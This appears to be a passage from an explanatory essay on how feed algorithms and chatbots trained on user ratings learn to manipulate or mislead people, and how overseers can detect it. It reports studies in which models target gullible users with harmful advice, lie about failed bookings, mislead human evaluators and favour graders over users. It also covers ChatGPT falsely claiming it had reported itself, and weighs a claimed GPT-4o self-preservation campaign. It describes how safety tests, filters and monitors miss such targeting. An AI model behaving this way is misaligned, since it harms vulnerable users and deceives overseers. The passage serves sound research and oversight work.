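Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the mismatch on the same platform, by then called X, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*. They studied 715 American users in September and October 2024, surveying them on 19 basic values, such as tolerance and tradition, and measuring the values expressed in the posts in their feeds. The accounts people followed generally matched their values, but within the "For You" feed the algorithm was more likely to amplify posts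 that conflicted with them.

Stanford HAI's summary, *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), attributes this to people engaging more with content they disagree with. The researchers' own account, reprinted by Fast Company Middle East as *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, is narrower. People liked plenty of posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to often clashed with those values, and the algorithm weighted replies much more heavily than likes. Replies made up only 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans, and the researchers' evidence suggests that Democrats objected more to the posts they replied to.

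The study was observational, so it can't by itself show that the weight on replies caused the mismatch. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, gave that explanation some support when he told users that the part of the system that predicts replies had been the largest source of posts that bait people into anger. He said staff had then given friends' posts a fifteenfold boost in that prediction, and that anger-baiting posts fell by an order of magnitude.

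None of this requires a long horizon or any change in the user. A system that predicts only the next reply will show more posts from politicians a user dislikes if that user has always argued with them. Training did find a weakness here, since people reply to what annoys them and may regret it later, but provocateurs have used that weakness for centuries. At least for a time, the overseers didn't see that their own reward favoured exploiting it. Facebook's staff realised only in 2019 that the posts spreading furthest under the previous year's formula were much more likely to be harmful. The users knew they were annoyed, but the company treated their replies as a sign of interest.

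### Feeds that change people

To find out whether a feed changes people's views, researchers have to assign it at random and measure those views afterwards. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did this with 4,965 American users of X in the summer of 2023, without the company's involvement. They paid each person to use either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks.

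Among the roughly 1,200 people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who did not. Their party loyalties and feelings about the other party did not measurably change. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on the political views of people who had been using it.

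The difference probably has to do with whom people follow. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and people who switched to it began to follow more of these accounts, which they keep following if they turn the algorithm off. The researchers found that these people's chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had never switched.

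This is good evidence that a feed changed people, but it supports only part of Russell's claim. He expected movement towards extremes, and the experiment found no increase in hostility between the parties. Other researchers did change such feelings by moving hostile posts up or down in X's feed. People who switched to the algorithm also used X more, but the posts it showed were already far more popular, averaging about 13,000 likes compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed. The experiment does not show that training favoured conservative posts because they made users easier to engage later. Those posts may have drawn more engagement immediately, or the ranking may have reflected the owner's preferences.

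The new follows resemble item B, since a followed account can supply posts for years. A learner with a long horizon would benefit from introducing people to prolific accounts. Those introductions could work by telling people about something they already wanted, without changing their tastes, and the experiment did not try to separate the two effects.

During the 2020 American election, researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones and found no effect on their political attitudes. Gauthier and colleagues think this may be because users kept following accounts they had found through the algorithm. The explanation is uncertain because the platforms differ, and the people on X who had chosen a chronological feed may have differed from other users in ways that Gauthier's team could not measure. But if it is right, an overseer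 who tests a feed by switching it off for existing users could find no effect on their views even though the feed had changed them.

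## Testing a language model trained on user feedback

An overseer who waits until a product has changed its users may no longer be able to detect the change. A chatbot's overseer can check earlier by training a copy on feedback from simulated users and examining what it learns. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used this method in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* to test whether a chatbot trained on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings would learn to manipulate the people who give them.

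### Training on simulated ratings

The researchers started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They then repeated four steps:

1. The chatbot replies to a batch of opening situations, which another language model wrote in advance.
2. A simulator, also a language model, reads each conversation from the user's point of view and rates the reply from 1 to 10.
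3. The top sixteenth of conversations count as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. The rest play no part in training.
4. Training makes the chatbot likelier to write replies like the first group and less likely to write replies like the second.

The simulator assigns a probability to each rating, and the reward is the average rating weighted by those probabilities. If it puts 60% on an 8 and 40% on a 9, the reply earns 8.4. The researchers continued training until the ratings stopped rising, then examined the version with the highest reward, since a company would probably choose that one.

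As with the hearts that Meta's users gave, training can only strengthen replies that the chatbot already happens to write.

| Setting | Opening situations | Turns | What training favoured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | 76,800 | 1 | Encouraging harmful habits |
| Booking a flight, hotel, event or restaurant | 12,800 | 2 | Hiding a failed booking |
| Advice on whether to try something harmful | 25,600 | 2 | Leaving out the risks |
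| Political questions | 12,800 | 1 | Agreeing with any opinion |

At first, all the simulated users were gameable, meaning that harmful replies could win their approval. In the therapy setting, users described a problem such as gambling or drinking and wanted the chatbot to support the behaviour. After training, the chatbot did so. For example, it told a pharmacist with a gambling habit that her plan to take medicine from work and sell it was clever.

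In the booking setting, the chatbot's attempt to book always failed, and the user could not see the error. Users gave low ratings when the chatbot mentioned the error. The chatbot learned to say that the booking had worked, to ask for more details as though nothing had happened, or to discourage the user from taking the trip. This behaviour closely resembles that of the assistant that hid a failed installation in Lang and colleagues' model, but here training actually produced it.

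The users who wanted advice were undecided about things like whether to start smoking. Those who went ahead had a good experience in the simulation, which could raise their later ratings. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, and many more users went ahead. On politics, it tended to agree with users even before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views.

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the original model almost never behaved this way outside the advice setting, and their method relied on chance to find replies that scored higher. They got similar results with Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

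Any overseer's list of manipulative tactics would include flattery, lying and leaving out risks, so the experiment provides little evidence about techniques no one has described. It does show how a familiar tactic can escape notice when the chatbot uses it on only a few people.

### When only 2% of users are gameable

Many real users would rate honest advice above encouragement to gamble, so the researchers mixed two kinds of user in the therapy setting. Each user had a short profile, as if the chatbot had kept notes from earlier conversations. The profiles suggested that gameable users were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. The simulated gameable users gave high ratings when the chatbot approved of their behaviour, while the others gave high ratings when it told them to stop.

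Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour among them and to give everyone else sound advice. In one example, a model trained with 10% gameable users received the same message twice from a man who had been off drugs for three days and was tempted to start again. It told him to go ahead when his profile described him as treating the chatbot's word as absolute truth, but encouraged him to stay off drugs when the profile described him as willing to examine how his addiction affected his family.

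An example with invented ratings shows why training favours this.

| Reply | Gameable user's rating | Other user's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Encourages the habit | 9 | 2 |
| Advises against it | 3 | 8 |

If 2% of users are gameable, a chatbot that always advises against the habit earns 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 8 = 7.90 on average. One that always encourages it earns 2.14. One that encourages it only for gameable users and advises everyone else against it earns 0.02 × 9 + 0.98 × 8 = 8.02, the highest possible average.

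The gain over honest advice is only 0.12 points, but training can still find it. The profile is part of the chatbot's input, so a thumbs up from a gameable user mostly makes the chatbot more likely to encourage users with similar profiles. The other 98% of users don't cancel this out, because their ratings mostly affect replies to profiles like their own.

The chatbot needs a clue to who is gameable, and the rarer such users are, the better the clue has to be. Let p be the probability that a user is gameable, given everything the chatbot has read. Encouragement earns more when

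9p + 2(1 − p) > 3p + 8(1 − p)

which simplifies to p > 1/2. Without a clue, p is 2%, or odds of 1 to 49. To bring the odds to even, a clue has to be 49 times as common among gameable users as among others. The researchers' profiles were strong clues, because they had written the two kinds of profile to be different.

Williams and colleagues also tried weaker and stranger clues to which users were gameable, with half the users gameable. In one version, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for gameable users and blue for the others. The chatbot learned to use the colour faster than it had learned to use gullibility. They suggest this is because a note calling someone gullible makes a safety-trained model more careful at first. When they removed the profiles and left only faint hints in the opening message, the chatbot struggled to tell users apart in a single reply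 but did so easily with two turns.

In another version, both kinds of user opened with the same message, so the chatbot had to work out which kind it was talking to during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others. If a short exchange can't separate them any better than that, the clue it provides is only 3.75 times as common among gameable users. By the calculation above, that would be far too weak to justify encouragement when 2% of users are gameable. Small minorities are therefore safer with a chatbot that has no memory of past conversations than with one that remembers months of them.

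### Why the average looks normal

A chatbot that harms every gameable user and nobody else behaves harmfully in 2% of its conversations. This can change a 0-to-100 score averaged over all conversations by at most 2 points, and a random sample of 250 conversations would include only about five with gameable users. In the invented example, the only visible change would be a rise in satisfaction from 7.90 to 8.02, which an A/B test on ratings would count as an improvement.

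Published safety tests also missed the problem. The researchers gave their trained models two tests of sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. One measures whether the model's answers to 1,070 quiz questions change when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether its feedback on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions is more favourable when the user claims to like the work. A third test measures how offensive the model's completions of 400 unfinished sentences are.

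The scores often didn't change after training, even when every user had been gameable. When 2% of users had been gameable, the trained model scored the same as the original. Nothing in a quiz question suggests that the person asking is gameable, so the model has no cue for the harmful behaviour.

The models' habits carried over to kinds of problem that the researchers had kept out of training, and sometimes to other settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice consistently lied about bookings. These tests would also have missed a habit that appeared only in the training scenarios.

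A test aimed at the right behaviour can still miss it if it examines only the text. The researchers used another language model to judge whether replies were harmful. It rated encouragement to overeat or overspend as harmful only when it was also given the information that the user was gullible. They estimated that without this information the harm score could not rise above about 85%, however badly the chatbot behaved.

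The chatbot's own explanations were no better a guide. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user. To rule out this justification, they wrote one profile in which thousands of doctors were certain that a drug would kill the user. Only one of 20 replies advised against taking it. Written reasoning may not reflect what produces a reply, so these explanations don't prove that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. But an overseer who relied on them would often have read that the advice was meant to help the user.

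### Safeguards that left the problem harder to see

Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data, but it improved the models' scores on the published tests. An overseer who compared the two versions on those tests would have preferred the one trained with safety data, although it was about as harmful in the therapy setting.

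Filtering worked better. Before each round of training, another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and removed those it judged harmful. The researchers tried versions with a plain instruction, a long list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm, and another that used the rejected replies as examples of what to avoid. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but no version was clearly the best.

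Filtering failed in two ways. In the therapy and political settings, the filter removed most of the obviously harmful conversations, but the chatbot learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that were left. In the booking and advice settings, the filter missed much of the manipulation. Its input showed that the booking had failed, and its instructions listed hiding errors as an example of deception. It stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

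This is the pattern Arbital described, in which a penalty on one bad option makes the nearest unpenalised one the best. The example is weaker than it looks because the researchers' instructions pointed towards the new tactic. They told the chatbot that users couldn't see errors, and the error message ended with an instruction not to suggest booking. Those instructions were there before training, so they don't explain why the behaviour increased, but they may have made the tactic much easier to find than in a real product.

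### What the simulation takes for granted

The simulated users were gameable because the researchers designed them that way. For a gameable user with a spending problem, they told the simulator that the person wanted approval for overspending, so approval predictably earned high ratings. The experiment shows how training on such ratings affects a model and how small a share of users needs to give them, but it does not show how many real people would.

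Williams and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the simulation were also unrealistic. Real booking tools don't fail every time, and people who try something harmful don't reliably enjoy it. The researchers say they aimed to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They tried conversations of up to ten turns, but training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase, so they learned little about slower forms of influence. Their main model is also far less capable than current ones.

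They did not train on feedback from real people because it would have been expensive and possibly unethical. They note that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do something very harmful occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. This is suggestive, but it rests on a handful of cases and doesn't separate the effect of training from the kind of people these platforms attract. Han and colleagues' experiment at Meta used real people's reactions, and the side effect they reported, that the model said goodbye too often, was harmless.

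### People who check answers for a living

A model can learn to mislead evaluators, who are on the overseer's side, as well as users. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They recruited 35 people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, to judge a model's answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge its code. The evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer and ten to judge each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They did not know whether the output came from the model before or after RLHF.

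The researchers trained one version of the question-answering model with a reward model built for this task, and another with a reward model built from general preferences between chatbot replies. For code, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because students in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs they accepted, before → after |
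|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved, so most of the extra approval was undeserved. The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less when it was wrong. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed all the evaluators' own tests while failing others. On programs, the evaluators spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests after RLHF, so they had not become lazier.

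The researchers also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the model trained on user feedback.

These findings have a serious problem. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, re-examined the code for the experiment. (Carroll also co-led the study of simulated user feedback.) They found that the training had cut the passages so short that 86 to 88% of the questions were impossible to answer. The reward model did not see the passage at all, so it could not tell whether an answer was correct. Training could therefore only reward the model for sounding right, and the model had no way to learn to answer correctly.

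Chandna and colleagues then repeated the general-reward training run, one of the original three, using a newer model and giving both models the full passage. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. So the missing text explains why the model didn't learn the task, but the misleading behaviour may also have depended on something else in the original set-up. They didn't repeat the tests on people or retrain the other two models. The code experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

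Wen and colleagues' finding that human evaluators accepted more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. It is much less clear that ordinary RLHF would produce such models. Chandna and colleagues accept that rewarding a model for human approval gives it an incentive to mislead people, and that deployed systems trained on user feedback have done so. They are doubtful about the case where models are trained on paid annotators' judgements.

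The same criticism applies to part of the simulated-user experiment. The booking always failed, so every honest reply disappointed the user and training had no honest replies to reward. In a fairer test, most bookings would succeed, and an overseer could see whether the chatbot still learned to lie about the few that failed.

Paid annotators have one protection that users lack. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only what works on annotators in general, whereas a chatbot with a memory can learn what works on a particular user.

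### Models that act on what they think the grader wants

The small model in the simulated-user experiment may have had no concept of ratings, but more capable models sometimes reason about them explicitly. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied this in versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the model's output.

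Such a model is hard to identify because it behaves just like an honest one whenever the grader rewards honesty. The researchers therefore trained two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. In the other, it was the reverse. The researchers then gave both copies a programming task they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

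| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version's honesty depended almost entirely on what it predicted would earn reward. In 14 other coding evaluations, the tendency to favour the grader over users or developers also rose on average during training. Training a different model, gpt-oss-120b, to cheat on tests raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 points.

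These models had not gone through safety training, and their rewards came from automatic task graders rather than users. The result may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an attempted replication for a training course, did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose makers published versions from before and after training with automatic graders.

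Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make some traits more common during reinforcement learning. Developers who knew which pressures favour misaligned traits could then address the cause. *Physics of RL* hypothesises that variety in the training tasks is one such pressure, making reward-seeking more likely to emerge. The hypothesis rests on a toy model in which enough variety let reward-seeking prevail even when it was very rare at the start.

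A simple calculation (not taken from either work) shows how variety can have this effect. Suppose that each time training rewards a habit, the odds that the model shows it rise by half. A habit that works on only one kind of task, and starts in 1% of replies to that task, must be rewarded 12 times there before it appears in more than half of those replies. A general habit of working out what the grader wants, starting in 0.01% of replies, must be rewarded 23 times to pass the halfway mark.

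With a single kind of task, the model learns the narrow habit before the general one. If training rotates among ten kinds, each narrow habit is trained in only a tenth of the rounds, so the model takes about 120 rounds to learn all ten, but still takes 23 to learn the general habit.

User ratings come from conversations on all sorts of topics, so a model trained on them could learn a general habit of working out what each person wants to hear. The transfer from harmful advice to lies about bookings fits that idea, but the experiment was not designed to test it.

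### Reading a clean result

If an overseer trains a copy of the chatbot on simulated feedback and finds no manipulation, the result means little unless the test could have detected it. The overseer can check this by adding a small group of gameable users with a known clue in their profiles, then seeing whether the chatbot learns to target them and whether the judge detects it. If the judge misses manipulation of this group, its failure to find any among the other users is no evidence that there was none.

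Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations like those used in training, since published tests may not contain the cue that triggers the behaviour. Sending the same message with different user profiles makes targeting easier to see, but only for the traits the overseer thinks to vary, and few people would think to vary a user's favourite colour. A model that filtered the training data shouldn't also be the only judge of the result, because any manipulation that remains is the kind it tends to miss.

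If the test passes these checks, a clean result is good evidence that this amount of training on these ratings does not readily produce overt encouragement of harm. It is weaker evidence about real people, because a language model playing a lonely person may not respond to flattery as a lonely person would, and it can't have a human weakness that nobody has described unless it learned it from human writing. Conversations of one or two turns also can't reveal influence that takes weeks.

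More capable models may also suspect that they are being tested. Højmark and colleagues show transcripts in which models, including GPT-5.5, treated a choice between the grader's and the user's preferences as a test and sided with the user. A chatbot that treated simulated users as a test might never write the harmful replies that training would otherwise strengthen, but might still write them to real customers. If the company keeps training on live ratings after release, the chatbot will also learn from people the simulation never included.

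## Watching a product in use for influence nobody listed

Simulated users can't show what months of conversation do to real people, so an overseer also has to watch the product after release. Searching conversations for known tricks misses any that nobody has listed. The overseer can instead look at what happens to the users. Suppose a random half of them gets a new version of a chatbot. If, three months later, that half is lonelier, deeper in debt or more confident in something false than the other half, by more than chance would explain, then the new version caused the difference, even if nobody knows how.

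This is outcome monitoring. It still needs a list of harms to look for, but the ways people's lives can get worse are much better known than the ways to influence them. Every reviewer might miss a phrase that makes lonely people reluctant to log off, but a survey might still find that those people are losing sleep.

### What the comparison needs, and how it misleads

An A/B test already splits users into random groups. To monitor outcomes, the company must also keep some users on the old version for months and survey both groups before and after the change. The questions can cover welfare (sleep, money, time with friends), beliefs (including whether users think they have made a discovery that experts missed) and regrets (whether they would spend the time the same way again). Engagement data can't replace the answers, because the company trained the chatbot to raise engagement.

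All these answers can mislead. A user whose judgement the chatbot has bypassed may feel grateful. Someone who leaves a bad job on good advice may be poorer for a while, and a version that explains the news well will also change people's beliefs. So a difference between the groups shows influence, but somebody still has to find out whether the influence was manipulation. The overseer at least knows by then which users' conversations to read and what needs explaining.

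The comparison also measures only how two versions differ, so if both flatter people equally, the groups will look the same. New users make the best comparison, because withdrawing a product may not undo the effects it has already had, as the experiment on X's feed suggested.

Comparing heavy users with light ones is easier but proves much less. In late 2024, OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people. The New York Times reports that the people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. OpenAI's safety researchers thought of nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some at the company considered the study too small and not rigorously designed. OpenAI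 set the idea aside and returned to it months later, after reports of severe effects on some users.

### How many people it takes

The objection about size has some force if the harm falls on only a small minority.

Statisticians often measure an effect in standard deviations, written d. With n people in each group, the difference between the two averages varies by luck with a standard error of √(2/n). A test at the usual 5% significance level treats a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of passing that mark (80% power), the true effect must be a further 0.84 standard errors, or 2.8 in all. So

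d = 2.8 × √(2/n), which gives n = 2 × 2.8² ÷ d², or about 16 ÷ d²

Suppose that an update makes every user worse off by 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to the 31st. Each group then needs 16 ÷ 0.5² = 64 people. If the update does this to only 2% of users, the smallest share of gameable users in the simulations, the average effect is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and each group needs 16 ÷ 0.01² = 160,000 people. Cutting the harmed share by a factor of 50 raises the required sample by a factor of 50², or 2,500.

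By the same formula, a study that split 981 people into two equal groups could reliably detect an average effect of about 0.18 standard deviations. If an update harmed only 2% of the people who received it, each of them would have to end up 9 standard deviations worse off for the study to reliably detect the harm, which is more than any ordinary questionnaire can record.

A large company has enough users. ChatGPT had 500 million a week in April 2025, and two groups of 160,000 would be fewer than one in a thousand of them. Getting them to answer surveys is harder. If one in twenty responds, the company has to invite 6.4 million people. The users harmed by the update may be the least willing to respond. If they respond half as often as everyone else, they supply about 1% of the answers, and each group needs about 630,000 answers rather than 160,000.

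Using the survey taken before the change reduces the number of people needed. If people's earlier and later scores have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores removes 49% of the variation, so about half as many people are enough. Asking about many outcomes increases the number needed. With 20 unrelated outcomes, each tested at the 5% level, a harmless update has a 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, chance of causing at least one false alarm. A threshold strict enough to prevent this nearly doubles the sample.

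Knowing who is vulnerable helps far more. Mental health professionals told the New York Times that ChatGPT's constant validation was especially risky for people prone to delusional thinking, who may make up 5 to 15% of the population. Suppose a questionnaire identifies the most delusion-prone tenth of users, and that tenth includes everyone who is harmed. A fifth of these users are then harmed, the average effect among them all is 0.1, and each comparison group needs only 1,600 people.

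| Whom the overseer compares | Share harmed | Average effect | People per group | People screened per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 2% | 0.01 | 160,000 | – |
| Exactly the vulnerable users | 100% | 0.5 | 64 | 3,200 |
| A tenth of users that includes all the vulnerable ones | 20% | 0.1 | 1,600 | 16,000 |
| A tenth of users chosen by an irrelevant trait | 2% | 0.01 | 160,000 | 1,600,000 |

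The irrelevant trait might be insomnia, if the overseer expected sleepless people to be more vulnerable than others and they weren't. The screening then takes a lot of work and gains nothing. Before 2025 an overseer might not have thought to ask about delusional thinking, and there may be no obvious trait to ask about when nobody has described the kind of influence involved. The overseer could search the data for any subgroup that did badly, but at a 5% significance threshold, a search of 100 subgroups will flag about five by chance, so any flagged subgroup needs a second test on new people.

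Severe harm is easier to detect. If the update makes 2% of users worse off by 2 standard deviations, 10,000 people per group are enough. The overseer can also count serious events instead of averaging a score. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 0.15% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. A comparison would need about 34,000 users per group to detect an update that doubled the first figure, and about 2.4 million to detect one that raised it by a tenth. An automated classifier can count such signs without a survey, so a company with 800 million weekly users could run even the larger comparison.

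OpenAI's published rates don't come from a comparison of random groups, so they don't show how many of these people ChatGPT affected, since some would have fallen ill anyway. Georgetown Law (2025) adds that OpenAI did not describe its method in detail and warned that later measurements might not be comparable. Also, if a chatbot discouraged people from mentioning their distress, counting signs of it in conversations would make the chatbot appear to have reduced it, a problem that surveys avoid.

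### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model, and OpenAI updated it every few months. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered people absurdly, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company published an explanation on 29 April and a fuller one on 2 May.

The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. The company promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. The second explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy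 in check.

Separate tests can miss this when two changes are harmless alone but harmful together. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest reply 6 and a flattering one 5, while users score them 6 and 8. With a 30% weight on users' ratings, the flattering reply earns 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 8 = 5.9, still less than the honest reply's 6. Now suppose memory lets the chatbot flatter people about things they care about, which raises the users' score for flattery to 9. This makes no difference if training ignores users' ratings, but with the 30% weight, the flattering reply earns 3.5 + 2.7 = 6.2, more than the honest one.

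Before the launch, the offline tests of behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the update. OpenAI's release checks did not test for sycophancy and did not yet include its research on emotional reliance. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI had to weigh their impressions against the test results, and it launched the update because users had responded well.

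OpenAI reversed the decision quickly. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night staff changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday they began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day. OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, including deception and problems with its personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy, give its testers' impressions more weight, run trials with volunteers in some cases, and describe each update's known limitations.

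The New York Times later interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The update, known internally as HH, was one of several candidates, and four employees said that users in the A/B test were more likely to return to it daily. According to OpenAI, hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees said that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. These statements could both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but the employees' account suggests the warning was much more specific than "slightly off".

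The restored version, GG, dated from late March. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company kept it because it had improved at mathematics, science and coding. An overseer who compared HH only with GG would have measured how much more HH flattered users but missed the flattery common to both versions.

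### One user's million words

In May 2025, over about three weeks and 300 hours, ChatGPT convinced Allan Brooks, who runs a small business in Canada, that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that the world's fate depended on what he did next. OpenAI had restored GG by then, so he was probably talking to the version meant to be the remedy. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Brooks had no history of mental illness. He broke free partly by consulting a rival chatbot, Google's Gemini.

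With Brooks's permission, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, read the whole exchange. He ran some of the classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had published in March 2025 to detect ways a chatbot validates its user. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that in a sample of 200 messages, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks. More than 90% affirmed that he was unique, according to Futurism.

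Adler produced these flags months after the event. OpenAI had not committed to using the classifiers on live conversations, so the figures don't show that anyone there saw a warning about Brooks and ignored it. The figures also come without a rate for ordinary conversations. Chatbots agree with people a great deal, and 85% means more if the ordinary rate is 20% than if it is 70%. Still, a company can run the same classifiers on random samples from two versions of a model, and OpenAI would have learned something about HH before launch if the rate had jumped.

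*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes how Brooks first asked ChatGPT to report itself to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it had, and that the conversation was awaiting human review. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT cannot report itself. Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support staff about the psychological harm he had suffered. They replied with advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him and, after he protested, with a general message about the mistakes chatbots make.

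A user who believed the false report would have had no reason to complain to anyone else, so the complaint would never have reached the company. This would keep the overseer ignorant, but nothing suggests that training favoured the false report for that reason. A model that has learned to please people will tend to say it has done what they asked, much as the simulated booking assistant did.

### The campaign to keep the model

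In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which validated people less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend. Many protested, and OpenAI brought GPT-4o back. Some anger remained, and in 2026 TechRadar linked it to a wider campaign to cancel ChatGPT subscriptions.

Some people think GPT-4o worked to preserve itself, and escaped retirement by gaining influence over its users. They point out that many of the protests seemed to be in GPT-4o's style, and that some copies of it apparently helped users draft appeals to OpenAI's staff.

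The other reading is that people were defending something they valued. GPT-4o was always available, did not judge them and was good at responding to their moods, and its replacement was worse at this. Someone who already writes everything with a chatbot will naturally use it to write a complaint too. On this view, the style of the protests shows only which tool the protesters used.

The second reading needs fewer assumptions and can explain most of the evidence for the first. A model that supports whatever its user wants will support a campaign to save it, even if it has no aim of its own. Researchers could test this by asking GPT-4o for help with one petition to keep it and another to retire it. An agreeable model would help equally with both, while a model trying to survive would do better work on the petition to keep it, or would bring up its retirement with people who had not mentioned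 it.

Users can value something that is bad for them, so the second reading doesn't settle whether OpenAI was right to bring the model back. A randomised comparison might have settled it. OpenAI could have moved users to GPT-5 in stages, choosing at random who went first, and asked both groups a few months later how they were sleeping, who they were spending time with and whether they missed the old model. The protests came only from people who cared enough to object, so they aren't evidence about users who were better off without it.

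Under either reading, a model is harder to withdraw when people are attached to it. The New York Times reports that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, in a message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. OpenAI had said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that it did not judge success by time spent or clicks, but did pay attention to whether people returned daily, weekly or monthly.

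### Unseen, or seen and discounted

Flattery was an option OpenAI could see. Its published rules for its models explicitly discouraged sycophancy, researchers had warned of it since 2021, and a rival, Anthropic, had built a test for it in 2022. OpenAI's own testers noticed that something was wrong before the launch. Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to trust the tests and A/B results over the testers' judgment. Unlike the overseer in the earlier example, who deducts points from a chatbot on noticing manipulation, OpenAI noticed a problem but imposed no penalty.

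OpenAI is more likely to have missed the effect on a small number of users. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence and child abuse, and were not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. But in 2020 OpenAI staff were already worried about emotionally vulnerable people using the company's technology, including through the companion app Replika. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research there, tested how the technology handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave detailed and disturbing guidance. She later said that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen".

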